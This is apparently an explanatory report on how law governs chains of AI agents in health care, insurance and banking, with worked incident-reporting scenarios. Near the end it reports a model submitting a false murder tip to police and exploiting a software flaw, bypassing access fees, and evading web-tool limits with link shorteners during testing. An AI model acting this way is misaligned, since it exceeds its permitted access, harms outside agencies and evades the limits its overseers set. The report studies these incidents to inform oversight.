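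The concern about idle cash gives banks a commercial motive, but it doesn't prove that the security problem is an excuse. How banks treat safer agents would be better evidence. Most of the security objections no longer apply if an agent has its own login and a signed instruction for each payment. If a bank let such an agent pay a roofer but not move savings to a rival, it would struggle to justify the refusal as fraud prevention.

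## Rules for agents in health care and insurance

A patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks her clinic for another 90-day supply. The clinic's first agent reads her record and lists her medicines. A vendor's agent checks the list for dangerous combinations, and the clinic's second agent sends the renewal to her pharmacy.

Last month, a heart specialist also put her on spironolactone. Both drugs raise potassium, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The specialist mentioned the new drug only in a letter, and the first agent left it off the list. The vendor's agent correctly found no dangerous combination among the drugs it was given, so the clinic's second agent sent the renewal.

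American law treats the three steps separately:

| Step | Main rule | Record it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Federal security rule for health data | Log of activity in the record system |
| Check for interactions | Privacy rules on vendors, and possibly medical device law | Contract with the vendor, plus test and design records if the software is a device |
| Send the renewal | Federal and state law on who may prescribe | Prescription in a licensed practitioner's name |

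The list that the clinic's first agent sent to the vendor is the best evidence of what went wrong, but none of these rules specifically requires the clinic to keep it.

### Logging access to health records

The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to providers, health insurers and their vendors. Section 164.312(b) requires them to record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic health information. It doesn't list what a log entry must contain. HIPAA requires firms to keep their security policies and other required documentation for six years, but it is less clear whether this covers raw logs.

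Firms have to review the logs as well as keep them. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million to settle a case involving the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office. Someone had used the login every day for a year without anyone noticing, which exposed about 80,000 patients' data. An agent whose credentials still work after its project ends creates the same risk.

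The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, but it defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access. An AI agent is arguably neither, so a clinic might comply while running ten agents through one account. The clinic should still give each agent its own identifier.

### Contracts with vendors that handle patient data

A vendor that receives identifiable patient data to do work for the clinic is a "business associate". Before sending it any data, the clinic needs a contract that limits how the vendor may use the data and requires it to have safeguards and report breaches. If the vendor passes the data to an AI model run by another company, that company normally becomes a business associate too and needs a similar contract with the vendor. An agent therefore can't lawfully send a patient's record to a new supplier it finds in the middle of a task.

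Under Article 28 of the GDPR and its UK counterpart, a vendor that processes data for a clinic needs the clinic's written authorization before it hires a subcontractor to process that data. If the authorization is general, the vendor must announce each new subcontractor in time for the clinic to object. HIPAA doesn't require the vendor to ask the clinic first, but an American clinic can get the same protection by putting it in the contract.

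The clinic can also avoid sending identifiable data. An interaction check needs drug names and doses, and perhaps the patient's age and kidney function, but not her name or record number. HIPAA allows a random code to link the answer to her record, as long as the code isn't derived from her details and the clinic doesn't disclose how to match it to her.

### When software becomes a medical device

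The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports or advises a health care professional.
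- The professional can review the basis for its advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The previous version, from 2022, excluded software that gave one specific recommendation from the exemption. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

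The vendor's agent probably qualifies for the exemption if it shows a physician the two drugs, the danger and the source of the warning. If it sends the same result directly to the agent that issues renewals, no professional can review the advice, and little argument for the exemption remains. The code is the same in both cases, so the vendor needs to know where the agent's answers go and should state in the contract which uses it supports.

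European law is stricter here. In *Snitem v Philips* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The software in that case helped doctors prescribe, so having a doctor in charge did not exempt it. British device law still derives from the directive the court interpreted.

### Approving changes in advance

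A manufacturer may need new FDA clearance when it changes a device significantly. That would be slow for software that changes every month, so since 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another.

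For example, the vendor might plan to retrain its interaction checker every three months and release each version only if it catches at least 98% of serious interactions in a fixed test. The EU AI Act likewise requires no new assessment for planned changes that the initial assessment covered.

Such a plan covers only the manufacturer's own device, which is a problem when another company's agent supplies the data. If an update makes the clinic's record-reading agent list brand names instead of generic ones, the vendor's checker could miss interactions it used to catch, even though the checker hasn't changed and still passes its own test. If the three agents each change once a month on different days, they form 36 new combinations a year, and no single company's plan covers them all.

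The companies could agree on a fixed format for the medicine list and rerun a shared set of cases through all three agents before changing any of them. The set should include drugs that appear only in letters, or the tests would miss the error in the lisinopril renewal. The vendor's plan could also list a change in the incoming data as a reason to retest.

### Disclosure rules for health record software

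A separate federal rule covers developers of government-certified health record software. Since January 2025, they have had to let users see 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply, such as the intended use, the training data and the results of validity and fairness tests. The software must also have fields for this information about other companies' tools, but the developer usually doesn't have to fill them in. A clinic that adds another vendor's agent could find those fields empty.

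In December 2025, the federal health technology office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. The requirements remain in force until a final rule repealing them takes effect. A clinic that relies on this information should ask for it in its contracts, so that it can still get the information if the requirements are repealed.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

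Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions under a twelve-month agreement signed in October 2025. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's proposal, which describes "a multi-agent AI system" but not how the agents divide the work. The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions written by a licensed provider. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

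A renewal works like this:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription data network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
4. The system asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and changes in health.
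5. If clinical guidelines support the renewal, the system sends it to the pharmacy. Otherwise, a physician decides.

The original workflow doesn't include the patient's full record from her regular doctor, so catching the spironolactone might depend on her mentioning it. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of AI Policy considered whether to make access to that record a condition of the trial. The State of Utah's undated slides, *Healthcare AI*, list improved record requirements among the changes to the trial.

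#### When a physician reviews

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, because 250 allergy renewals provide very little evidence about blood thinners, which are also on the list. But 250 is still a small sample, and even if physicians found no dangerous errors in it, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

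In a letter of April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic trial and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This reason applies only to phase 1. The two sides have since formed a working group.

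#### Early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, all from phase 1. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's recommendation | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 appropriate at first review, 698 after a second physician reviewed the disagreements |
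| Don't renew | 280 | 193 appropriate, 87 overly cautious |

The second review raised agreement on renewals from 91% to 97%. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it, so the second review could not lower the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

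Another company in Utah's program, Legion Health, must meet a stricter test for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists this measure as a benchmark but sets no figure.

The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates don't by themselves show that a tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. A physician who reads only the system's summary would probably approve the lisinopril too, because the summary wouldn't mention the spironolactone.

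About three months into the trial, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the state thought unlikely to harm typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the trial benefited patients.

#### Reports, records and liability

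Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the system agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. A final report, due within 30 days of the agreement's end, covers harm, complaints and lawsuits. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to report errors at handoffs between agents.

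Doctronic promises to log every decision point, which could help an investigator find such errors. But the agreement also exempts its system from a state requirement to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, so the patient may know less about her renewal than the state can find out.

A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. The state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", but the agreement is more lenient. In it, the state promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber, if she relied on the system and didn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. A patient might therefore have a malpractice claim over a renewal for which the state has agreed not to discipline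 the physician.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts haven't worked out how to decide such a claim, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

#### Federal law and the next trials

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe these drugs and the prescriber to authorize refills. Naming a physician on each renewal may satisfy these requirements, but this is untested when the physician hasn't looked at the case. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lowers the immediate risk for Doctronic but doesn't bind a court.

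Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. The program has meanwhile grown to include new prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a trial in which Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams to new patients. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500. In the same article, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review. It looks more like a medical device than a renewal system does, because it analyzes images of patients' faces and, after the first 100 patients, prescribes without a clinician's prior review.

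### What studies of clinical agents have measured

Most studies score the final answer, not the handoffs between agents. In a study cited in Doctronic's proposal, the company's system and clinicians gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of 500 urgent-care cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Those figures don't show whether one agent lost information that another needed.

Dividing work among several agents can help them stay accurate under heavy workloads. Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave AI systems batches of tasks such as finding facts in records and calculating doses. As the batches grew from 5 tasks to 80, a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. The accuracy of a team with an orchestrating agent fell from 90.6% to 65.3%, so the team still got about a third of the tasks wrong under the heaviest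 load.

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring handoffs. It examined 3,600 cases handled by six kinds of medical agent teams. Common failures included overriding a correct minority view and losing important information when the agents combined their findings. The teams were answering research questions, so the study can't show how often a clinic's agents would omit a drug.

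The evidence on handoffs between people is better. Starmer and colleagues (2014) found that medical errors fell by 23% after nine children's hospitals trained doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. The study had no control group, and agents may fail for different reasons, but it does support a standard handoff record with required fields, such as the source of each entry in the medicine list and the documents the agent didn't read.

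### Limits on algorithmic denials of care

Health insurers use similar networks to decide whether to pay for care. Suppose a patient needs rehabilitation after breaking a hip. One agent reads her notes, a vendor's agent predicts that she will need 17 days, and a third drafts a letter ending payment on day 17.

Insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older and disabled people, can't rely on an algorithm's prediction alone when deciding whether to cover a patient's care. Federal rules in force since 2024 require them to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Medicare agency said in guidance that insurers could use algorithms to help predict the length of a stay but had to assess the patient's actual condition before ending coverage. A physician or other professional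 with relevant expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, and the notice must give specific reasons.

California has had a similar law, SB 1120, since January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can make that decision. A tool can't base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect the tool. The law covers state-regulated health plans, but federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage.

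Both sets of rules depend on how carefully the human reviews the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of how the system worked. An insurer should record what the reviewer opened and for how long, as evidence of how carefully the case was reviewed.

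The GDPR restricts automated decisions more tightly when they use sensitive data such as health records. An insurer in the EU can base a solely automated decision on such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for nursing-home care. They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, or about four hours for a 17-day stay. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

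The best-known claim in the case is that the algorithm has an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appealed won that often. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. But if so few patients appeal, an insurer can't treat a lack of appeals as evidence that its denials were right.

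In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, since UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling didn't decide whether nH Predict had made them.

Like a bank that buys credit scores, an insurer in this position should record how often its reviewers' decisions differ from the prediction. It should also check what it has promised in its plan documents before it gives an agent a larger role.

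### How state insurance supervisors examine AI

States supervise most American insurance. The NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by the end of 2025. The bulletin mainly explains how existing laws on unfair practices apply to AI. States that issue it expect each insurer to have a written AI program covering governance, risk controls, testing and internal audit.

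Under the bulletin, insurers should investigate a vendor before using its system and, where appropriate, secure contract terms that allow audits and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. A commissioner can ask for the contract, the audit results and the validation of the vendor's model. In the hip case, the insurer would need to obtain evidence from the vendor about the 17-day prediction before anyone asked for it.

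The NAIC has also drafted an evaluation tool to help examiners ask consistent questions, and twelve states agreed to test it in 2026. In one part, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and for what. The other parts cover governance, the details of high-risk systems and the data they use. An insurer could list the note reader, the predictor and the letter writer as three separate systems and rate only the predictor as high-risk. But if the note reader missed a second fracture, the predictor would underestimate the stay. An examiner should therefore also ask for the complete records of a few denials and follow each from the patient's notes to the letter.

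## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Examiners may take a year to reach the file on a wrong refund or a wrongly denied claim. A firm must by law report more serious failures to an authority, sometimes within hours of noticing them.

### From event to final report

Reporting usually takes six steps:

1. The firm detects the event through its own monitoring, a customer's complaint or a call from a vendor.
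2. It classifies the event by comparing it with the definition in each law that might apply.
3. It works out who must report. In a chain of agents, this can be the firm that uses them, the vendor that supplies one of them, or the developer of the underlying model.
4. It sends a short first notice.
5. It investigates the cause and limits the damage.
6. It files a final account.

A firm often has to classify an event before it knows the cause, so lawmakers ask for little at first. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets out what financial firms must report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The first notice describes the incident and how the firm discovered it. An intermediate report adds the business processes affected and any temporary fixes, and the final report gives the root causes and the cost. The regulation doesn't list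 which agent made the error or how the work passed between agents among the required details, so a bank has to include them in its account of the root causes.

An investigation can also destroy evidence. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which covers serious incidents, requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A vendor that finds a bad instruction in its agent should stop the agent and save a copy of its version, memory and settings before rewriting the instruction.

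### Deadlines and when they start

The last three rows of the table apply to developers of the most capable AI models, and the other rows apply mainly to firms that use or supply agents.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in force for uses such as lending: starts December 2, 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Provider or deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
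| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Major technology or payment incident | Firm becomes aware, then classifies the incident as major | 4 hours from classification and 24 from awareness; update within 72 hours; final report a month later |
| GDPR (EU; the UK version is similar) | Company that controls the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Company becomes aware | 72 hours |
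| US banking agencies' rule | Banks | Computer-security incident that materially disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to | Bank determines that this has happened | 36 hours |
| Same rule, for vendors | Bank's service provider, to the bank | Incident that materially disrupts or degrades the service for 4 hours or more, or is reasonably likely to | Vendor determines that this has happened | As soon as possible |
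| US medical device rule | Manufacturer | Death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | Manufacturer becomes aware | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
| US health data breach rule (HIPAA) | Health providers and insurers | Improper use or disclosure of unsecured patient data, unless the risk is low | Firm knew, or should have known | 60 days to patients, and to the government if 500 or more people are affected |
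| FCA's general notification rule (UK) | Financial firms | Matters such as a problem that threatens adequate service and could seriously harm a customer | Firm becomes aware | Immediately |
| MAS technology risk notice (Singapore) | Banks | Malfunction or security incident with a severe, widespread effect on operations or a material effect on service | Bank discovers it | 1 hour; root-cause report within 14 days |
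| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | No fixed starting point | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers it | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York; not yet in force: starts January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Developer learns of it, or has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours |

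When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many hours it allows. An American bank has 36 hours from when it determines that a reportable incident has happened, so if that takes three days, it can report on the fifth day and still be on time. The EU rule is stricter because its 24-hour limit starts when the bank becomes aware of the incident. But if the bank classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification to report, so slow classification delays the report there too.

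The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) requires US banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred. The agencies had proposed counting from when a bank believed "in good faith" that one had occurred, but changed this after commenters objected that it was too subjective. Several commenters also wanted 72 hours, to match the GDPR and New York's financial regulator, but the agencies kept the 36-hour deadline.

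HIPAA's reporting deadline makes the least allowance for ignorance. The clock starts on the first day a firm would have known of a breach if it had used reasonable diligence. Suppose a clinic's AI agent sends a patient's record to a supplier that has no contract to handle it, and monitoring software flags the transfer on March 1. If nobody reads the alert until April 1, the clinic probably has only 30 of its 60 days left to report the breach. If a vendor is legally the clinic's agent, the vendor's knowledge also counts as the clinic's.

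None of these rules settles whether a firm "becomes aware" when only its software has detected an incident. A bank should assume that an unread alert will count against it.

#### Firms that use or supply agents

A deployer that identifies a serious incident under the AI Act must inform the provider first and then the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields.

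The Act also limits double reporting. Under Article 73, a provider whose sector already has equivalent reporting duties has to report only breaches of fundamental rights law. If DORA counts as equivalent, a bank that built its own lending agent would report an outage under DORA alone, but would report unlawful discrimination by the agent under the AI Act. A software vendor that supplies the same kind of agent may have no equivalent duties, and would then have to report every kind of serious incident under the AI Act.

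In American health care, hospitals have 10 working days to report a death that a medical device may have contributed to, but physicians' offices are exempt. If a pharmacist catches the dangerous lisinopril renewal from the earlier example in time, quite possibly nobody has to report it, because the vendor's interaction checker didn't malfunction and no data leaked.

Some operators of critical services have reporting duties that clearly cover automated systems. A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a financial trade, must notify the Commodity Futures Trading Commission if a hardware or software malfunction materially impairs an automated system. If an agent stopped trades from settling, the clearing house would have to report it even if no attacker was involved.

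#### Developers of frontier models

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few banks or vendors will ever do. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow:

- Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
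- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's law largely follows these definitions but allows much less time to report. Neither law helps a bank find out that the model inside its vendor's agent has started misreading decimal points, so the bank depends on its contract with the vendor for that information.

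### The refund error repeats over a weekend

On Friday at 20:00, the vendor updates the agent that reads merchants' records, and the agent starts dropping decimal points. Every hour, 50 customers who disputed $480 receive $4,800. The vendor notices on Saturday at 22:00 but doesn't call the bank until Sunday at noon, when the bank stops the payments. By then, 2,000 customers have received $8.64 million too much. The bank made 700 of those refunds, overpaying by about $3 million, in the 14 hours between the vendor's discovery and its call.

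If the bank is in the EU, with the same amounts in euros, it has to decide whether this is a major incident under DORA. The law covers payment incidents whether or not technology caused them, so an incident can count without a cyberattack. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident must affect critical services, which include financial services that need authorization, such as payments. It must also meet two of several thresholds, unless it involves certain kinds of malicious access.

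The error lasted 40 hours, which exceeds the 24-hour threshold. Another threshold is €100,000 in costs and losses, before any recoveries. Even if a supervisor didn't count the overpayments, the bank would exceed this second threshold once staff, letters and legal advice cost more than €50 per customer.

It is less certain that the incident would meet other thresholds. Repeated complaints from different customers would meet one, but customers who received ten times what they asked for may not complain. Another would be met if the affected payments exceeded 10% of the service's average daily value. These payments total €9.6 million, which is nearly five times the daily value if the service is defined as refunds (€2 million a day), but under 1% if it is defined as all payments (€1 billion a day). The bank should decide what counts as one service before an incident occurs.

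Suppose the bank classifies the incident as major on Sunday at 15:00. Its first notice is due by 19:00 that day, because banks get no extra time for weekends on the first two reports. If it files at 19:00, the intermediate report is due by Wednesday at 19:00 and the final report a month after that.

The same weekend looks very different under the other rules:

| Rule | Does the clock start? | Why |
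|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes, Sunday 12:00 | Supervised payment service, over 24 hours, costs above €100,000 |
| MAS notice | Possibly, Sunday 12:00, with notice due by 13:00 | Covers malfunctions, if the effect on customers is material |
| FCA rule | Probably, Sunday 12:00 | Isn't limited to cyber incidents |
| US vendor's duty to tell the bank | Possibly, Saturday 22:00 | Wrong answers for more than four hours arguably degrade the service |
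| US 36-hour rule | Probably never | No outage, and few of the bank's customers affected |
| GDPR | Probably never | No breach of security |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Never | A refund agent isn't high-risk, and overpayment isn't a listed harm |
| HIPAA and device rules | Never | No patient data or medical device |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Never | No critical safety incident |

The American bank's position is the least certain. The 36-hour rule covers accidental failures as well as attacks, but it requires actual harm to an information system or its data, and that harm must materially disrupt the bank or be reasonably likely to. The agencies' seven examples all involve outages, attacks or system failures. None describes a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers. If the bank has a million customers, the error affected 0.2% of them. A small bank where the same 2,000 customers made up a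 quarter of the total would find it much harder to argue that nothing material had happened.

Such a bank should call its regulator anyway. The agencies encourage banks to do so when in doubt and generally don't expect to penalize a mistaken notice.

The vendor must also decide on Saturday night whether to notify the bank. If its duty to notify applies, waiting 14 hours probably doesn't count as "as soon as possible". The vendor must notify the contact the bank has named. If the bank hasn't named one, it must notify the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, or two people with comparable jobs (OCC, 2021). A bank that wants such calls to reach its refunds team should name a contact who works weekends.

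The gap in the American rules would matter more if the bank had underpaid its customers instead. If 2,000 customers received $48 instead of $480, they would be short $864,000, and the 36-hour reporting deadline probably still wouldn't apply. In Europe, the AI Act's category of serious harm to property doesn't obviously cover such an error either. The draft guidance considers how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and the bank can repay the missing money.

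If an attacker broke into the EU bank's payment systems and altered one refund, the incident would count as major under DORA because of the unauthorized access, even if the sum were tiny. The GDPR's reporting deadline would probably start to run too.

### A false tip found after 72 days

Organizations can meet these deadlines only if someone notices the problem. In July 2026, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and its developer took more than two months to find out.

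Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects tips about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the form as someone who might know about a case.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip, and the site marks it as spam | 0 |
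| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it and stops the automated test | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because a spam filter had kept it from investigators. They found no sign that their systems had been breached.

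Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and turned off internet access for internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behavior.

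Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A 15-day limit that started on discovery, like California's, would not have made the notice any faster. New York's 72-hour limit would have sped it up by six days but would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery. In any case, neither law's definition seems to cover a false tip that hurt nobody.

Earlier incidents were also discovered late. According to The Decoder, Anthropic began a review of its cybersecurity tests in July and found that its models had reached real organizations' systems, in some cases as early as April. Four days after the review began, Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organizations. It couldn't reach one of them, and two hadn't noticed anything.

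A false submission is hard to detect because the form can accept the text, the website can return a thank-you page, and the agent's log can show a completed task. Random checks won't catch many such cases, since a firm that reads 1% of its agents' runs has a 1% chance of finding an error that happens once. The firm would do better to hold or review every action that reaches someone outside it, such as a form, an email or a payment, and randomly sample the rest.

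### Duplicate reports and missing ones

One event can require several reports. If an EU bank's agent leaks thousands of credit files, the bank may have to report to its financial supervisor within 24 hours and to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Staff trying to stop the leak then have to describe it twice, in different terms.

Shared forms reduce some of this work. DORA already has standard templates for financial firms across the EU, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) notes. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a common format for incident reports in 2025. In November of that year, the European Commission proposed a single online entry point where firms could file the reports required by several EU laws.

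Even with a common form, the triggers for reporting would still differ. The bank would have to decide whether the $4,800 refunds were a major incident, a data breach or neither. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies a similar difficulty within a single law, because companies may judge the threshold for a "serious" incident differently.

Under-reporting is probably the larger problem. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare reports with patients' records. Classen and colleagues (2011) searched 795 records from three American hospitals and found 393 cases of harm by three methods combined, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. A federal inspection in 2012 found that hospital reporting systems captured about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't recognized the events as reportable. Agents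 could do better here, because software can file a report whenever a payment breaks a rule, but it can't report an error that no rule covers.

Fear of publicity also discourages reports. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and the American banking agencies treat incident notices as confidential. But secrecy keeps other firms from learning from these failures. Anthropic left out the names of the organizations in its October report, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case as a result. A regulator can reduce both problems by keeping the original report private and publishing the cause of the incident without naming the firm.

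### Would near-miss reporting help?

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a $4,800 refund that the bank's software blocks. The American banking agencies originally proposed to cover potential harm, but dropped this after banks and others objected to the burden. An incident now counts only if it actually harms a system or its data. The medical device rule is broader, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that would likely kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

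Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting scheme. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

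The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the program in 1976. NASA removes names from reports and sends out warnings about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

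The scheme has collected more than two million reports and has clearly identified hazards that airlines and regulators went on to fix. It is much harder to show how many crashes the scheme prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Reports are also voluntary, so their number doesn't measure how common an error is.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in health care and found some evidence that reporting led to better procedures, but little that it improved results for patients. Collecting reports is easier than using them, so a scheme needs enough staff to study them and someone with the power to act on the findings.

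The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that distinguishes AI incidents from hazards that could have led to one. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry on the earlier security tests, with an AI-written summary. Because the monitor draws on news coverage, it couldn't have recorded the false murder tip before October, and it misses errors that aren't newsworthy.

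Those are the errors banks most need to share. In the earlier example, the vendor's agent misread one amount in 10,000, and fifty banks each sent it 1,000 requests a day. Over six months, each bank would see about 18 errors. DORA requires most financial firms to check every month for recurring incidents with the same apparent cause and to count them together. But if each error cost €4,320, one bank's total would be about €78,000, below the €100,000 threshold. Quite possibly none of the fifty would report anything, although together they would have overpaid about €3.9 million.

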